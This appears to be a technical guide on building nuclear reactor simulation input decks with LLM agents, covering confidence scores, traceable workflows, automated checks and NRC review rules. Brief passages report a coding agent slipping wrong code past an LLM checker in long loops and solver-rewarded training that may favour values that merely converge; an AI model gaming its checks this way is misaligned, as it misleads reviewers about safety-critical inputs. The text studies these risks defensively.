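4.60 MPa, 4.6 MPa, 46.0 bar, 4,600 kPa, 667 psia, 652 psig, 4.58 MPa, 46.2 bar, 4.61 MPa and 4.20 MPa.

1. Record the value, the unit and any stated conditions for each answer. A strength at 20 °C and a strength at 600 °C are answers to different questions.
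2. Convert everything to one unit. The 652 psig is a gauge reading, so the engineer has to add atmospheric pressure (14.7 psi) before converting it to 4.60 MPa. Without this step it would become 4.50 MPa and look like a disagreement.
3. Choose a tolerance and put values in the same group only if all of them lie within it. Comparing only neighbouring values is not enough, because 4.50, 4.54, 4.58 and 4.62 each differ from the next by less than 1% but span almost 3%.
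4. Calculate the share p of answers in each group. The agreement is the largest share, and the entropy is again −Σ p ln p.

With a tolerance of 1%, nine answers form one group and the 4.20 MPa answer forms another. The agreement is 90% and the entropy is 0.33. Grouping by exact text would have produced ten groups and an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers.

The tolerance should be smaller than any difference that matters to the figure of merit. For temperatures, a fixed number of degrees works better than a percentage, since 1% of 300 °C is 3 degrees but 1% of the same temperature in kelvin is 5.7 degrees.

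### Nine matching answers from the wrong table

Suppose that the 4.60 MPa comes from a table for the plant's other reactor, and that the tank in this analysis is at 4.20 MPa. The agreement is still 90%, but the majority answer is wrong, and a majority vote would discard the only right one. In the calculation, the tank would then start to inject water earlier than it would in the plant.

Each answer is the sum of three parts:

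answer = true value + shared error + random error.

The random error in the nine matching answers is about 0.01 MPa. The error they share is 0.40 MPa, 40 times as large. If the engineer asked a thousand more times, the average would settle more precisely at 4.60 MPa.

Repeating a question therefore reveals random errors but not systematic ones. If an agent invents a pipe roughness and gives 0.02, 0.15 and 0.3 mm in three conversations, the differences show that the value was made up. But if it always uses the textbook value of 0.045 mm, the answers agree even when that value is wrong for the pipe. Farquhar and colleagues make the same distinction and state that their method does not help with systematic errors.

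Such errors are common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from the gpt-4.1 family, which 53 members of a graduate computing course had collected with 50 answers per question in each run. On 28% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems with four options, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it. The participants wrote their own prompts, so these errors persisted across different wordings. The answer key may have been wrong for some of the questions.

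Changing how a question is presented can expose errors that repeating it misses. When Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 questions, gpt-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56% of them. Part of its earlier agreement had come from the position of the options. With plant data, an engineer could similarly ask the model for the tank pressure once from the table and once from the drawing, or ask for the table's title along with the value. In this case, the title would show that the table belongs to the other reactor.

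### Repeated questions at Idaho National Laboratory

Repeated answers can also agree on a value but omit the condition that makes it valid. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) give a nuclear example in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*. They wanted checks that any user could apply without machine-learning expertise, so they asked their laboratory's GPT-4o-based assistant three questions, each worded three ways.

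The team asked the assistant three times for the stiffness (Young's modulus) of Inconel 690, a nickel alloy. It answered 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals (GPa), all reasonable at room temperature, without mentioning temperature. But stiffness falls as the metal heats up, to 125.5 GPa at 2000 °F (1,093 °C), where a value of 208 would be 66% too high. Repeating the question did not reveal this dependence, but the assistant named temperature at once when the team asked what mattered most for the value.

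Lybeck and colleagues also calculated the cosine similarity of the answers, which is based on how often each word occurs. Two answers that differed only in the number, 211 and 208, were 95% similar. The answer of 207 was only 63% similar to the answer of 211, mostly because it also included advice to consult a data sheet. The team considers the measure less useful for numerical questions. Grouping answers by numerical tolerance prevents extra words from affecting the comparison.

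The other technical example shows the same weakness in text. All three answers stated that stress slows control room operators down, but none mentioned that some kinds of acute stress speed them up and lead to more errors.

Nine answers from one assistant illustrate the problem but don't establish an error rate. The team also asked each set of questions within one conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. Asking each question in a separate conversation would avoid this. Their main conclusion, that a model can be confidently wrong, agrees with the larger studies of 2026.

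### Agreement between different models

A second model from another company might not share the first one's errors. The engineer can measure how far two models do share them by asking both the same questions with known answers, several times each, and pairing every answer from one model with every answer from the other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the ratio

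pairs with the same wrong answer / pairs with at least one wrong answer.

Five answers from each of the two models make 25 pairs. Suppose both models give the right answer three times and the same wrong answer twice. Both answers are right in nine pairs. In four of the other 16, both answers are wrong and the same, so the ratio is 4/16, or 25%. Two numbers would count as the same if they agreed within the tolerance.

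Models from different companies share many errors. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 science questions. Both were wrong on 14, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those, compared with about five expected by chance. gpt-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. Sánchez also found that six companies' models tended to fail on the same questions, although the link between their failures was half as strong under a different grading method.

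Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), an October 2026 test on legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice questions make such matches more likely, because there are few wrong options. But more accurate models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they shared more of their errors.

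Disagreement between models is a good reason to open the source document. Agreement is weak evidence that a number is correct, because two models that read the same badly labelled table can easily return the same wrong value.

### Trained correctness predictors

Researchers can train a simple classifier to predict from a language model's internal activations whether its answer is right, instead of relying on agreement. They train the classifier on activations recorded for answers they have already marked right or wrong.

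A language model's internal activations can indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the activations that was almost unrelated to the stated confidence. Using this signal to adjust the stated confidence improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The method requires access to the activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

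A classifier also learns only the kinds of error in its training examples. In the 2024 tests by Farquhar and colleagues, such a classifier did worse than semantic entropy, and its performance fell further when the new questions came from a different dataset. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses the model's activations to estimate semantic entropy from a single answer, without sampling several. Because it predicts how much sampled answers would differ in meaning, it should miss the same systematic errors as semantic entropy.

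Another kind of predictor compares an answer with a reference text. *Improving Reliability of Large Language Models for Nuclear Power Plant Diagnostics* (Agarwal, Reeves and colleagues, 2024) splits answers into single facts and uses a model to check whether the reference supports each one. The model's judgments matched a human's 87% of the time. Such a checker would approve the 4.60 MPa if it were given the wrong table as its reference.

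### Selective answering

Any of these scores can decide which answers a tool returns and which it leaves to a person. The engineer first runs the tool on questions with known answers, such as entries from old decks that someone has verified. Then the engineer chooses a threshold, and the tool returns only answers that score above it. In this invented example, the score is the agreement among ten answers, and there are 500 verified entries:

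| Minimum agreement | Share answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40 of 500 | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| 70% | 86% | 17 of 430 | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 70% | 7 of 350 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 48% | 3 of 240 | 1.3% | 3.2% |

A higher threshold reduces the error rate but leaves more entries for people to handle. Raising it from 90% to 100% agreement would avoid four mistakes but add 110 entries to the manual work. Studies of selective answering often call the share of questions answered "coverage", which is a different quantity from the coverage of a prediction interval.

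The improvement can be much smaller than in this example. In Ding's study, gpt-4.1 was wrong on 52% of the GPQA results. Accepting only answers with at least 80% agreement removed about a quarter of the results, but 48% of the rest were wrong. When the smaller gpt-4.1-mini was prompted to reason step by step, the same threshold reduced its error rate from 42% to 28%, with 59% of the results accepted. Reasoning made the answers more accurate but only slightly strengthened the link between agreement and correctness. In a smaller check with newer models, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These questions are harder than reading a value from a document, so the error rates are a poor guide to plant data. But they show why the engineer has to set the threshold using the model and kind of question they will actually use.

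### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention adds a statistical guarantee to selective answering. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes several versions:

- COIN calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate, like the last column of the table, and chooses a threshold that keeps the bound below a target. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%.
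- Conformal risk control and a newer method called LEC control errors on average. LEC usually allows the tool to answer more questions, but an unlucky set of verified entries can leave the actual error rate above the target.
- The paper's own method is simpler to apply, but its guarantee is only approximate for a limited number of verified entries.

If the engineer tries several thresholds and picks the most convenient one, the bounds in the table no longer hold with 95% confidence. The engineer then has to use a method that corrects for trying several thresholds, or test the chosen threshold on new entries.

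The guarantees for a fixed set of verified entries generally assume exchangeability, as in ordinary conformal prediction. A new model version or a new type of document can break this assumption. Taking all 500 entries from two decks can also break it, because one misread table may cause 20 errors at once. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets its thresholds on held-back data but claims no conformal guarantee, including under such changes.

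*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) instead adjusts its rule as questions arrive, using feedback on earlier answers. Its guarantee tightens as the number of questions grows. An engineering office would have that feedback only if someone kept checking answers.

Conformal methods can also correct numerical intervals. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to estimate quantities to the nearest power of ten. Intervals that the models stated as 99% contained the right answer only about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, asking for 90%, 95% or 99% made almost no difference, with actual coverage of 63%, 59% and 64%. The team then measured how far the right answers lay outside the intervals on known questions:

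s = max(lower bound − true value, true value − upper bound).

They sorted these values and widened every new interval at both ends by the value at the conformal rank. This raised coverage to about the stated level. The models are old, but the correction works with any model.

Correcting a model's intervals to reach 95% coverage works less well when most answers are accurate and a few are far off. If 4% of the values come from a wrong table, the 95% intervals can stay narrow and miss all of them. If 6% do, the correction has to widen the intervals enough to cover some of these errors, which makes every interval too wide to use.

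### What the score may decide

Confidence scores help reviewers decide which entries to check first. In the invented example, the 150 entries with less than 90% agreement contain 33 of the 40 mistakes, whereas 150 entries chosen at random would contain about 12. The tool can also abstain when a score is low, leaving a visible gap in the deck instead of a doubtful number.

Accepted entries still need checking with either use. At the 90% threshold, a 400-entry deck would have about 280 accepted entries, and an error rate of 2% would leave five or six mistakes among them. The sampled answers agree on these mistakes, so more samples are unlikely to reveal them. The engineer should check every accepted entry that strongly affects the figure of merit and a random sample of the others.

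None of the methods above yields a number that can be used in a 95/95 statement about the plant. A score of 95% does not measure how wrong the value might be in the other 5% of cases. If the tank pressure is not 4.60 MPa, it could be 4.20 or 0.46 MPa, and each would give a different peak cladding temperature.

COIN comes closest to a 95/95 statement because it can show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. But this is a bound on the share of wrong answers, while the safety case needs a bound on temperatures. In an input deck with 280 accepted entries, a 5% error rate would mean 14 wrong values, and every run of the system code would use all of them.

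An engineer could obtain a 95/95 bound on a language model's errors for a narrow family of values, such as heat capacities, by testing it on at least 59 randomly chosen cases with known answers. This would not require the model's own confidence, and the bound would apply only to values of the same kind. For most such values, the engineer could instead look them up in the handbook that supplied the known answers.

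## Building the workflow so that every number can be traced and recomputed

An engineer needs to know which document a value came from to look it up, and needs the same inputs and software to recompute a result. A workflow that includes an AI tool can meet both conditions if the language model selects and arranges information and qualified software does the calculations. Qualified software means programs that an organisation has tested and approved for the purpose, such as a system code or a unit converter.

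*LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) tested this division of labour on a steering problem. A simulated vehicle had to reach a target without touching obstacles, and GPT-4o received 60 descriptions of such tasks in ordinary English. When it planned the route itself, it solved 7. When it only wrote the positions of the obstacles and the target into a file, and a control program called Dionysos calculated the route, the number rose to 34. In the other 26 cases, the file was wrong.

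The rule therefore removes many errors, but not those the model makes when reading the source. Most of the workflow below is meant to expose these errors.

### From the source document to the archive

1. **Extract.** The language model reads the approved documents and returns each value with its unit, document, revision and page. A short program then searches the cited page for the number. This exposes many invented values, but it can't tell whether the number comes from the right row, and it doesn't work for values read off a figure.
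2. **Write a structured file.** The values go into a file that a person can read and a program can process. The file should also state whether a value is a safety limit or an operating value, a distinction that gave Gordian trouble.
3. **Mark assumptions and gaps.** Every value has a status, and a missing value stays empty.
4. **Obtain approval.** A named engineer approves the file. The software then stores a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
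5. **Generate the deck.** A fixed program turns the approved file into an input deck. It stops if a value is missing.
6. **Run.** The system code runs the deck.
7. **Check.** Software tests the deck and the results for the errors described later in this section.
8. **Archive.** The archive holds the source documents, prompts, model versions and settings, the approved file, the deck, the versions of all software, and the results.

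A few lines of the file from step 2 might look like this (all invented):

| Entry | Value | Status | Source or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection line flow area | 0.05 m² | Read | Drawing 12, revision C, sheet 2 |
| Injection line length | 12 m | Read | Drawing 12, revision C, sheet 3 |
| Injection line volume | 0.60 m³ | Calculated | Area × length |
| Pipe roughness | 0.045 mm | Assumed | Textbook value for steel, no plant source found |
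| Valve closing time | | Missing | Not in the documents supplied |

Only the steps before the approved file may vary between runs, because a language model can read the same documents twice and give different answers. In *RADIANT-LLM*, Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 the same 12 questions twice about a library of 100 documents, with identical settings. On average, 47% of its claims in the first run had no support in the documents, compared with none in the second. Archiving the prompts and the model version records how the values were produced, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can reproduce them. From the approved file onwards, however, a rerun should give the same deck every time and the same results apart from rounding differences between computers.

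Saving the prompts takes little effort if software assembles them. *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (Liu, Abulawi and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that train critical heat flux models. A supervising agent fills in each prompt with exact file paths from a central record, and the system can log the text it sends. A separate file lists the finished stages, so the work can stop and resume.

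### AutoSAM

AutoSAM, which Abulawi and colleagues presented in March 2026, comes close to this workflow. Its agent has seven tools. One reads whole spreadsheets and another reads whole text files. Two more search PDFs and images, using a vision model to describe each figure in words. The PDF tool also cites the pages it used. One tool gives the agent instructions for writing a deck, one checks the deck, and one runs Python code.

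The agent collects the extracted values and their sources in a YAML file, which people can read and edit as plain text. The agent also lists gaps and labels the values it assumed. An engineer can correct and approve the file before the agent writes the deck.

After approval, AutoSAM departs from the design rule by having a language model write the deck. The prompt for this step includes an instruction to infer any missing blocks, boundary conditions and solver settings from engineering best practice. The model could therefore add an unapproved value or miscopy an approved one. AutoSAM's checking tool looks for missing blocks and can test units, connections and boundary conditions, but a plausible wrong value could pass. A simple remedy would be a program that lists every value in the deck that differs from the approved file or doesn't appear in it.

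The team tried AutoSAM on four cases that the agent had not seen before:

| Case | Inputs | Behaviour the team expected |
|---|---|---|
| Unheated vertical sodium pipe, 1 m long | Spreadsheet with 30 values | Constant temperature, falling pressure |
| Fuel channel with temperature feedback | Spreadsheet with 49 values | Reactivity falls smoothly as the inlet warms by 100 K in 10 seconds, then levels off |
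| Core of the Advanced Burner Test Reactor, a sodium-cooled design | Diagram and PDF | Uneven flow through five parallel channels, rising coolant temperature |
| Primary loop of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment | Diagram, PDF and extra data from the user | Highest temperature near the core outlet, cooling across the heat exchanger |

All four decks ran and showed the expected behaviour. In the first two cases, the agent used all 79 spreadsheet values. In the other two, it extracted 45 of 51 expected items from text and all 37 from images. Abulawi and colleagues caution that these figures describe how information flows through the tool and are not a formal assessment of its quality.

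Another reason for caution is that the 37 image items include positions and lengths that the agent deduced from the diagrams. Even if the items were independent, 37 successes out of 37 would show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above 92%. The paper's text doesn't name the language model, so it's unclear how far the figures apply to current models.

The decks ran even though the six text items were missing, so a completed run does not show that the input is complete. The team did not compare any deck with a correct one written by an analyst and left that comparison for future work. The tests therefore show only that the decks run and produce plausible trends, and a pipe diameter 10% too large would probably have produced the same trends.

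### Other tools and their tests

SAFRI is a modelling platform for a system code called PANTHER. *Reinforcement Learning-Enhanced Large Language Models for Automated Modeling of Nuclear Thermal-Hydraulic Systems* (2026), published in June, describes an agent that learned to build SAFRI models partly from the solver's response. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 6,003 examples of SAFRI commands. It then had the agent build whole systems and rewarded it for valid parameters, correct connections, a workable order of commands and a converged solution. The study uses three main measures of success for a whole system:

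- Syntax success means that the commands run without an error that the agent fails to repair.
- Topology success means that the components form a complete network, with the intended connections and no loose ends.
- Physical convergence means that the solver reaches a steady state within 5,000 iterations, with small remaining errors in its equations and overall mass and energy imbalances below 0.5%.

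On 50 test cases, the agent scored 100%, 90% and 72.4% on these measures before the solver-based training, and 100%, 100% and 88.8% after it. GPT-5, which had no training on SAFRI, reached convergence in 58.6% of cases. The trained agent's convergence rate was 77% on 20 cases from plant types and scenarios that were new to it.

A model can achieve physical convergence without matching the plant. For example, a deck with the wrong pump speed can converge to the wrong steady state and count as a success. Solver-based training may encourage such errors. The agent can revise parameters after a failed run, and according to the study, the solver's feedback helps it adjust friction settings. But a friction value that makes the run converge may not be the plant's value. The reported scores measure whether the model's connections match the intended design, but not whether its values do. Because the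 agent receives the design data in a structured file, a program could compare the model with that file after every repair and send any change back for approval.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for MELCOR No-Coding*, trained small models to write input for MELCOR, a code for severe accidents. Their test problem was a row of 2 to 21 tanks in which water runs down from the top tank. They counted mainly formatting faults, such as missing or wrongly numbered entries, and recorded whether MELCOR ran. Files from Ministral-8B had more faults than those from LLaMA-3-8B, yet a high share of the Ministral files ran. They conclude that successful runs are not enough and that someone has to check the values. However, they report no value-by-value comparison, although they were well placed to make one because every training example paired a description with a correct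 input file and the cases varied only the number of tanks, the temperature and the pressure.

Texas A&M's retrieval system, RADIANT-LLM, was tested more strictly, against reference answers written by experts. The system has to cite a document and page or figure for its claims, and should refuse to answer a question about a figure if it can't find a suitable one. The 12 test questions were about a 27-page design report for a used-fuel storage facility. GPT-5.2's average correctness score was 0.98 out of 1 when the library held only that report. With about 250 documents in the library, the score fell to 0.86 and 8% of claims had no support.

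The models were especially prone to inventing numbers when they read figures. In a separate test on single pages, GPT-4o overlooked two labelled dimensions, 10 ft and 6 ft, and GPT-5.1 invented dimensions of 2 ft and 4 ft. Across 15 questions, 48% of GPT-4o's claims lacked support when it worked from its own descriptions of the figures, compared with 10% when it used GPT-5.2's descriptions. An archive should therefore record which model read the documents and which answered the questions.

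Ndum and colleagues also tried to check citations automatically by comparing them with the correct ones. Wrong pages near the correct page scored so similarly to it that no threshold could separate them, so people had to open the cited pages.

Liu and colleagues also had a reference to check against, because their agents worked on the public critical heat flux measurements. The agents, which used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, produced a model that was more accurate than the lookup table and about as good as one that experts had built.

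*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a facility where a deck-writing agent could be given a comparable test. The facility has three connected loops with electric heaters. Its team calibrated a SAM model of the facility and compared the model with measurements. An agent could write a SAM deck from the facility's documents. The team could then compare that deck with its own, entry by entry, and compare the results of both with the measurements.

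### Automatic checks

Software can run all the checks below without a language model. Each finds certain errors and misses others, so a workflow needs several.

| Check | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the deck with the approved file | Miscopied, changed or added values | Errors in the approved file |
| Check units and dimensions | Missing units, a diameter entered as an area | A pressure labelled bar when the source gives psi |
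| Check physical ranges | Negative lengths, slips by a factor of 1,000 | Wrong values of a normal size |
| Balance mass and energy against documented values | Wrong flow, power or temperature | Most wrong loss coefficients |
| Add up the height changes around each loop | Missing or reversed pipes, wrong elevations | Wrong diameters |
| Compare the result with a hand calculation | Errors in the quantities that the formula uses | Effects that the formula leaves out |
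| Rerun from a clean state | Unrecorded edits, leftover data, missing files | Any error that the archive reproduces |

Range checks have to be specific to each component. The hydraulic diameters in SAFRI's training data run from 5 mm to 0.80 m. If an agent read 20 mm as 20 inches, the resulting 0.51 m would pass a check against that range but fail one that limited core channels to 10 to 30 mm.

The height check matters most where gravity drives the flow. Suppose the pipes in a closed water loop rise by 4.0 m in total but come down by only 3.6 m. If the code accepts this, the missing 0.4 m acts like a small pump. With water at 750 kg/m³, it adds

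750 × 9.81 × 0.4 = 2,900 pascals

of driving pressure that doesn't exist in the plant. The simulated water could then circulate without any heat.

A clean rerun is especially important for agents that build a model step by step. The SAFRI agent writes each new piece of code to run in the same session as the earlier pieces, so the finished model could depend on a variable left over from a failed attempt. To rule this out, a program can start with an empty folder, rebuild the deck from the approved file and compare it with the original. It can then run the rebuilt deck and compare the figures of merit.

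For the hand calculation, an engineer chooses a simple formula and programs it once. The program should take its inputs from the source documents rather than the deck, so that errors in the deck don't carry over.

### An energy balance that finds one error and misses another

In steady operation, the power that the coolant removes from the core is

power = mass flow × heat capacity × temperature rise.

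A system code conserves energy, so its output satisfies this equation even if the flow rate in the input deck is wrong. The check can find a wrong flow rate only if it uses a temperature or power from the plant's documents.

Take the 250 MW sodium-cooled core from the AutoSAM tests, with coolant entering at 628 K. Suppose the design documents also give an outlet temperature of 783 K and a flow of 1,270 kg/s, and that sodium's heat capacity is 1.27 kJ/kgK (these three numbers are illustrative). The documented values agree, because

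1,270 × 1.27 × 155 = 250,000 kW.

Suppose the agent swaps two digits and enters 1,720 kg/s. With the documented temperatures, that flow would remove 339 MW, or 35% more than the core produces, so the check fails. Without the check, the code would calculate a temperature rise of only 114 K and an outlet temperature of 742 K, which is 41 K below the actual value.

The tolerance depends on the quality of the documented values, and may have to be wide if they come from measurements. At the Texas A&M facility, each coolant thermocouple is accurate to 1 K and each flow meter to 5%. At full heater power (15.7 kW) and a water flow of 0.5 kg/s, the water warms by 7.5 K. With two thermocouples, the measured rise is uncertain by about 1.4 K, or 19%, so the balance can't reliably reveal a flow error much smaller than 20%. At 0.1 kg/s, the rise is 38 K, and the combined uncertainty of the thermocouples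 and flow meter drops to about 6%.

A wrong loss coefficient can pass even a perfect energy balance. The form loss coefficient K gives the pressure lost at a bend, junction or change in pipe size:

pressure loss = K × ½ × density × velocity².

Sodium with a density of 850 kg/m³ enters the model at 3.25 m/s, so each unit of K adds about 4.5 kilopascals of pressure loss. If K should be 2 but the input deck contains 20, the loss is 90 kilopascals instead of 9. The model prescribes the inlet velocity, so the total flow stays the same. The power and the overall temperature rise don't change either, and the energy balance still closes.

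Abulawi and colleagues describe a real error of this kind in the same test case. The agent traced high pressure in the system to a wrong form loss value and corrected it, but only after a user raised a concern about the pressure. A hand calculation of the pressure drop would find such errors more dependably.

A loss coefficient that is too low is more dangerous, because it can make cooling look better than it is after the pumps stop. Hot coolant then rises and cold coolant sinks, and the flow settles where this driving pressure equals the losses around the loop:

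density × β × ΔT × g × H = K × ½ × density × v².

Here β is the coolant's thermal expansion coefficient, ΔT the temperature rise, g the acceleration due to gravity, H the height of the cooler above the core, v the velocity and K the loss coefficient of the whole loop. At a given power, ΔT is inversely proportional to v, so v is proportional to K^(−1/3) and ΔT to K^(1/3).

If the deck's loss coefficient K is half the true value, the calculated flow is 26% too high and the temperature rise 21% too low. An energy balance won't reveal the mistake, because the errors in flow and temperature rise cancel exactly (1.26 × 0.79 ≈ 1). Comparing the steady-state temperatures with the design documents won't reveal it either, because the pumps set the flow in steady state. The engineer needs a documented pressure drop for the loop or has to trace each large loss coefficient to its source.

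### Checking by a second AI

Developers often add a second language model to check the first. In the steering tests, Bayat and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the checker. It compared the English description with the generated code, listed any differences and sent them back for correction. The number of correct files rose from 34 to 39 out of 60, and the checker blocked all but a few of the wrong ones.

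The team limited the exchange to two rounds. In longer loops, the coding agent sometimes got past the checker with code that looked valid but was wrong. The team didn't report how often this happened, but a simple calculation shows why long loops are risky even if the agent learns nothing about the checker.

Suppose a draft contains an error, the checker overlooks it 20% of the time, and the agent fixes only 20% of the drafts that the checker rejects. With a single check and no corrections, the wrong draft has a 20% chance of acceptance. Every failed correction gives the error another chance to slip through. If the checker sees the draft again after each of up to two corrections, the chance rises to

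0.20 + 0.64 × 0.20 + 0.64² × 0.20 = 41%.

With no limit, it is 0.20 / (1 − 0.64), or 56%. The calculation assumes that the checker's misses are independent between rounds and that it accepts every correct draft. The loop also produces correct drafts that a single check would not, so it is still useful if the agent can usually fix the error. But the errors that remain after many rounds tend to be the ones the checker can't detect.

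The same problem arises when the checker is a simulation code. The agents that Liu and colleagues built rewrite a failed script until it runs, and the published procedure sets no limit on the number of attempts. SAFRI limits its agent to three attempts. If all three fail, as happens in about 6% of cases, the software gives the user the failed command, the partly built model and the solver's last message. Such a limit is sensible for any correction loop, as is a log of every value the agent changed.

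The checker may also share the first model's errors, as the earlier comparisons between models showed. The risk is probably greater when the same model is also the checker, as GPT-4o was in the steering tests.

A second model is more useful if it extracts the values without seeing the first model's answers. Fixed code can then compare the two lists and mark every difference in the approval file. This doesn't expose errors that both models share, but it avoids the correction loop because neither model can revise its answer to satisfy the other. Fixed code is also better for comparisons that need no judgment. In the example that Bayat and colleagues gave their checker, the description put one boundary at 5.0 and the code put it at 8.0. Once both numbers are in structured files, a one-line program finds that difference every time.

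## Organising human review so that it finds errors

Checks by fixed code and a second model will still miss some plausible errors in an input deck, such as a tank pressure that both models took from the wrong table. People have to find those errors, and how many they find depends on how the review is organised. Engineers have little evidence from their own field on how best to organise it.

### What the rules require

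Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations has set quality-assurance criteria for nuclear plants since 1970. Criterion III, in the August 2026 text published as CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, requires owners to verify their designs. Thermal, hydraulic and accident analyses fall under this requirement. The people who verify a design must be different from those who "performed the original design", but they can work for the same organisation. The criterion gives three examples of how to do it:

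- In a design review, other engineers read the work and question it. They can find faulty reasoning, but will probably miss a plausible wrong value unless they open the source document.
- An alternate or simplified calculation, such as the hand calculations in the previous section, reaches the result by another route and can reveal a wrong input.
- A test measures how a prototype performs under the most adverse design conditions. It can't reveal an error in its own pass mark. A building that leaks too much would still pass a leak test based on the false limit in the Idaho draft.

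Criterion III doesn't specify how thorough the verification has to be. DOE's *Configuration Management* (2003), a standard for Energy Department facilities, requires the verifier of a design change to confirm that the inputs and constraints are right and that the calculations are complete and correct. Checking inputs is especially important for a deck written by an agent.

Owners can use ASME's NQA-1, an industry standard for nuclear quality assurance, to turn such criteria into procedures. The rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 includes Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. Under Appendix T, owners could still use NQA-1 for this purpose or choose another suitable standard. Appendix T would be open only to plants that closely copy one already built and operated, and it would still require verification by people other than those who did the work. Nuclear News' *A closer look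 at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for public comments on the proposal.

### Who counts as the author of an AI draft

Neither appendix mentions AI. Suppose an engineer, Anna, gives an agent the plant documents, the agent writes an input deck, and Anna reads and approves it. Someone could argue that the agent performed the design, so Anna is a different individual and can verify it. The only person to check the deck would then be the one who chose the documents and wrote the prompt.

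The equivalent rule for storing spent fuel, section 72.146, leaves less room for this argument. In the text on FindLaw, it excludes anyone "responsible for the original design" from verifying it, and Anna is responsible even if she hasn't typed any values. Treating reactor analyses the same way would be prudent. Anna would then count as the author, so when she approves the extracted values, as a user of AutoSAM does, she would be checking her own work. A colleague, Ben, would have to verify the deck.

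A second language model can't replace Ben, because "individuals or groups" presumably means people. He could use one as a tool, but Appendix T would extend software quality assurance to programs used for design verification. Owners would have to document and control this software throughout its life, which is difficult if a provider can change the model without notice.

Under Criterion I, an owner may delegate quality-assurance work to "contractors, agents, or consultants" but remains responsible for the programme. (Agents here are people or firms acting for the owner.) An owner who buys an AI tool therefore can't pass this responsibility to the vendor.

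### How automation bias affects a reviewer

Ben may satisfy the rule and still find few errors, because the agent's output influences what he looks for. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the tool didn't flag it. For example, the agent lists three gaps in the plant data, and Ben assumes there isn't a fourth. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows the tool despite evidence against it. For example, Ben sees 0.05 m² on the drawing but accepts the agent's 0.06 m², perhaps because he assumes the agent used a newer revision.

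Stein reviews experiments from medicine and aviation:

| Experiment | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI advice on diagnoses, 2023 | Clinicians in 13 US states | Accuracy rose by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points |
| Systematically biased AI advice, same study | Same group | Accuracy fell by 11.3 points |
| Biased advice with explanations, same study | Same group | Accuracy fell by 9.1 points |
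| Deliberately wrong readings of heart traces, 2003 | Medical residents | Accuracy fell from 57% to 48% |
| GPT-4 advice on chest pain, 2025 | Physicians | Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one patient group and from 63% to 80% for another |
| Several studies of computer advice, mostly before 2013 | Clinicians | They replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases |
| False engine alarm in a simulator, 1998 | Pilots | They shut the engine down, though they had said they would not |

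In the 2023 study, the harm from biased advice was roughly three times the benefit of accurate advice, so biased advice in 20% to 28% of cases would cancel the benefit of accurate advice in the rest. A tool that erred less often than that would improve the average but still introduce mistakes that clinicians would not have made alone. That may be acceptable across thousands of diagnoses, but a single wrong value can decide whether a reactor calculation passes.

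None of these experiments tested engineers. Only the 2025 trial used a language model, and Stein reports how much the model's advice helped but not how often physicians accepted its mistakes. Ben can also often look up the right answer, unlike a doctor with an uncertain diagnosis. The percentages therefore can't predict how many wrong deck entries he will miss. But the tendency to accept wrong advice probably carries over to engineers, since it appears in several professions and affects even experts, though to a lesser degree.

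A nuclear review can take months, giving people time to think, and usually involves several layers of checking. Stein argues that it also brings dangers that develop slowly. After months of mostly correct values, Ben may come to believe that checking is rarely worth the effort. His ability to do the analysis by hand may fade, and each member of a team may assume that someone else has checked. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag.

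Effective review requires more than a formal sign-off. Stein cites an experiment in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, whereas merely having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. He also describes two incidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. The crews were supposed to supervise the system, but their training had put too little emphasis on checking its classifications independently.

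### What happens when the volume grows

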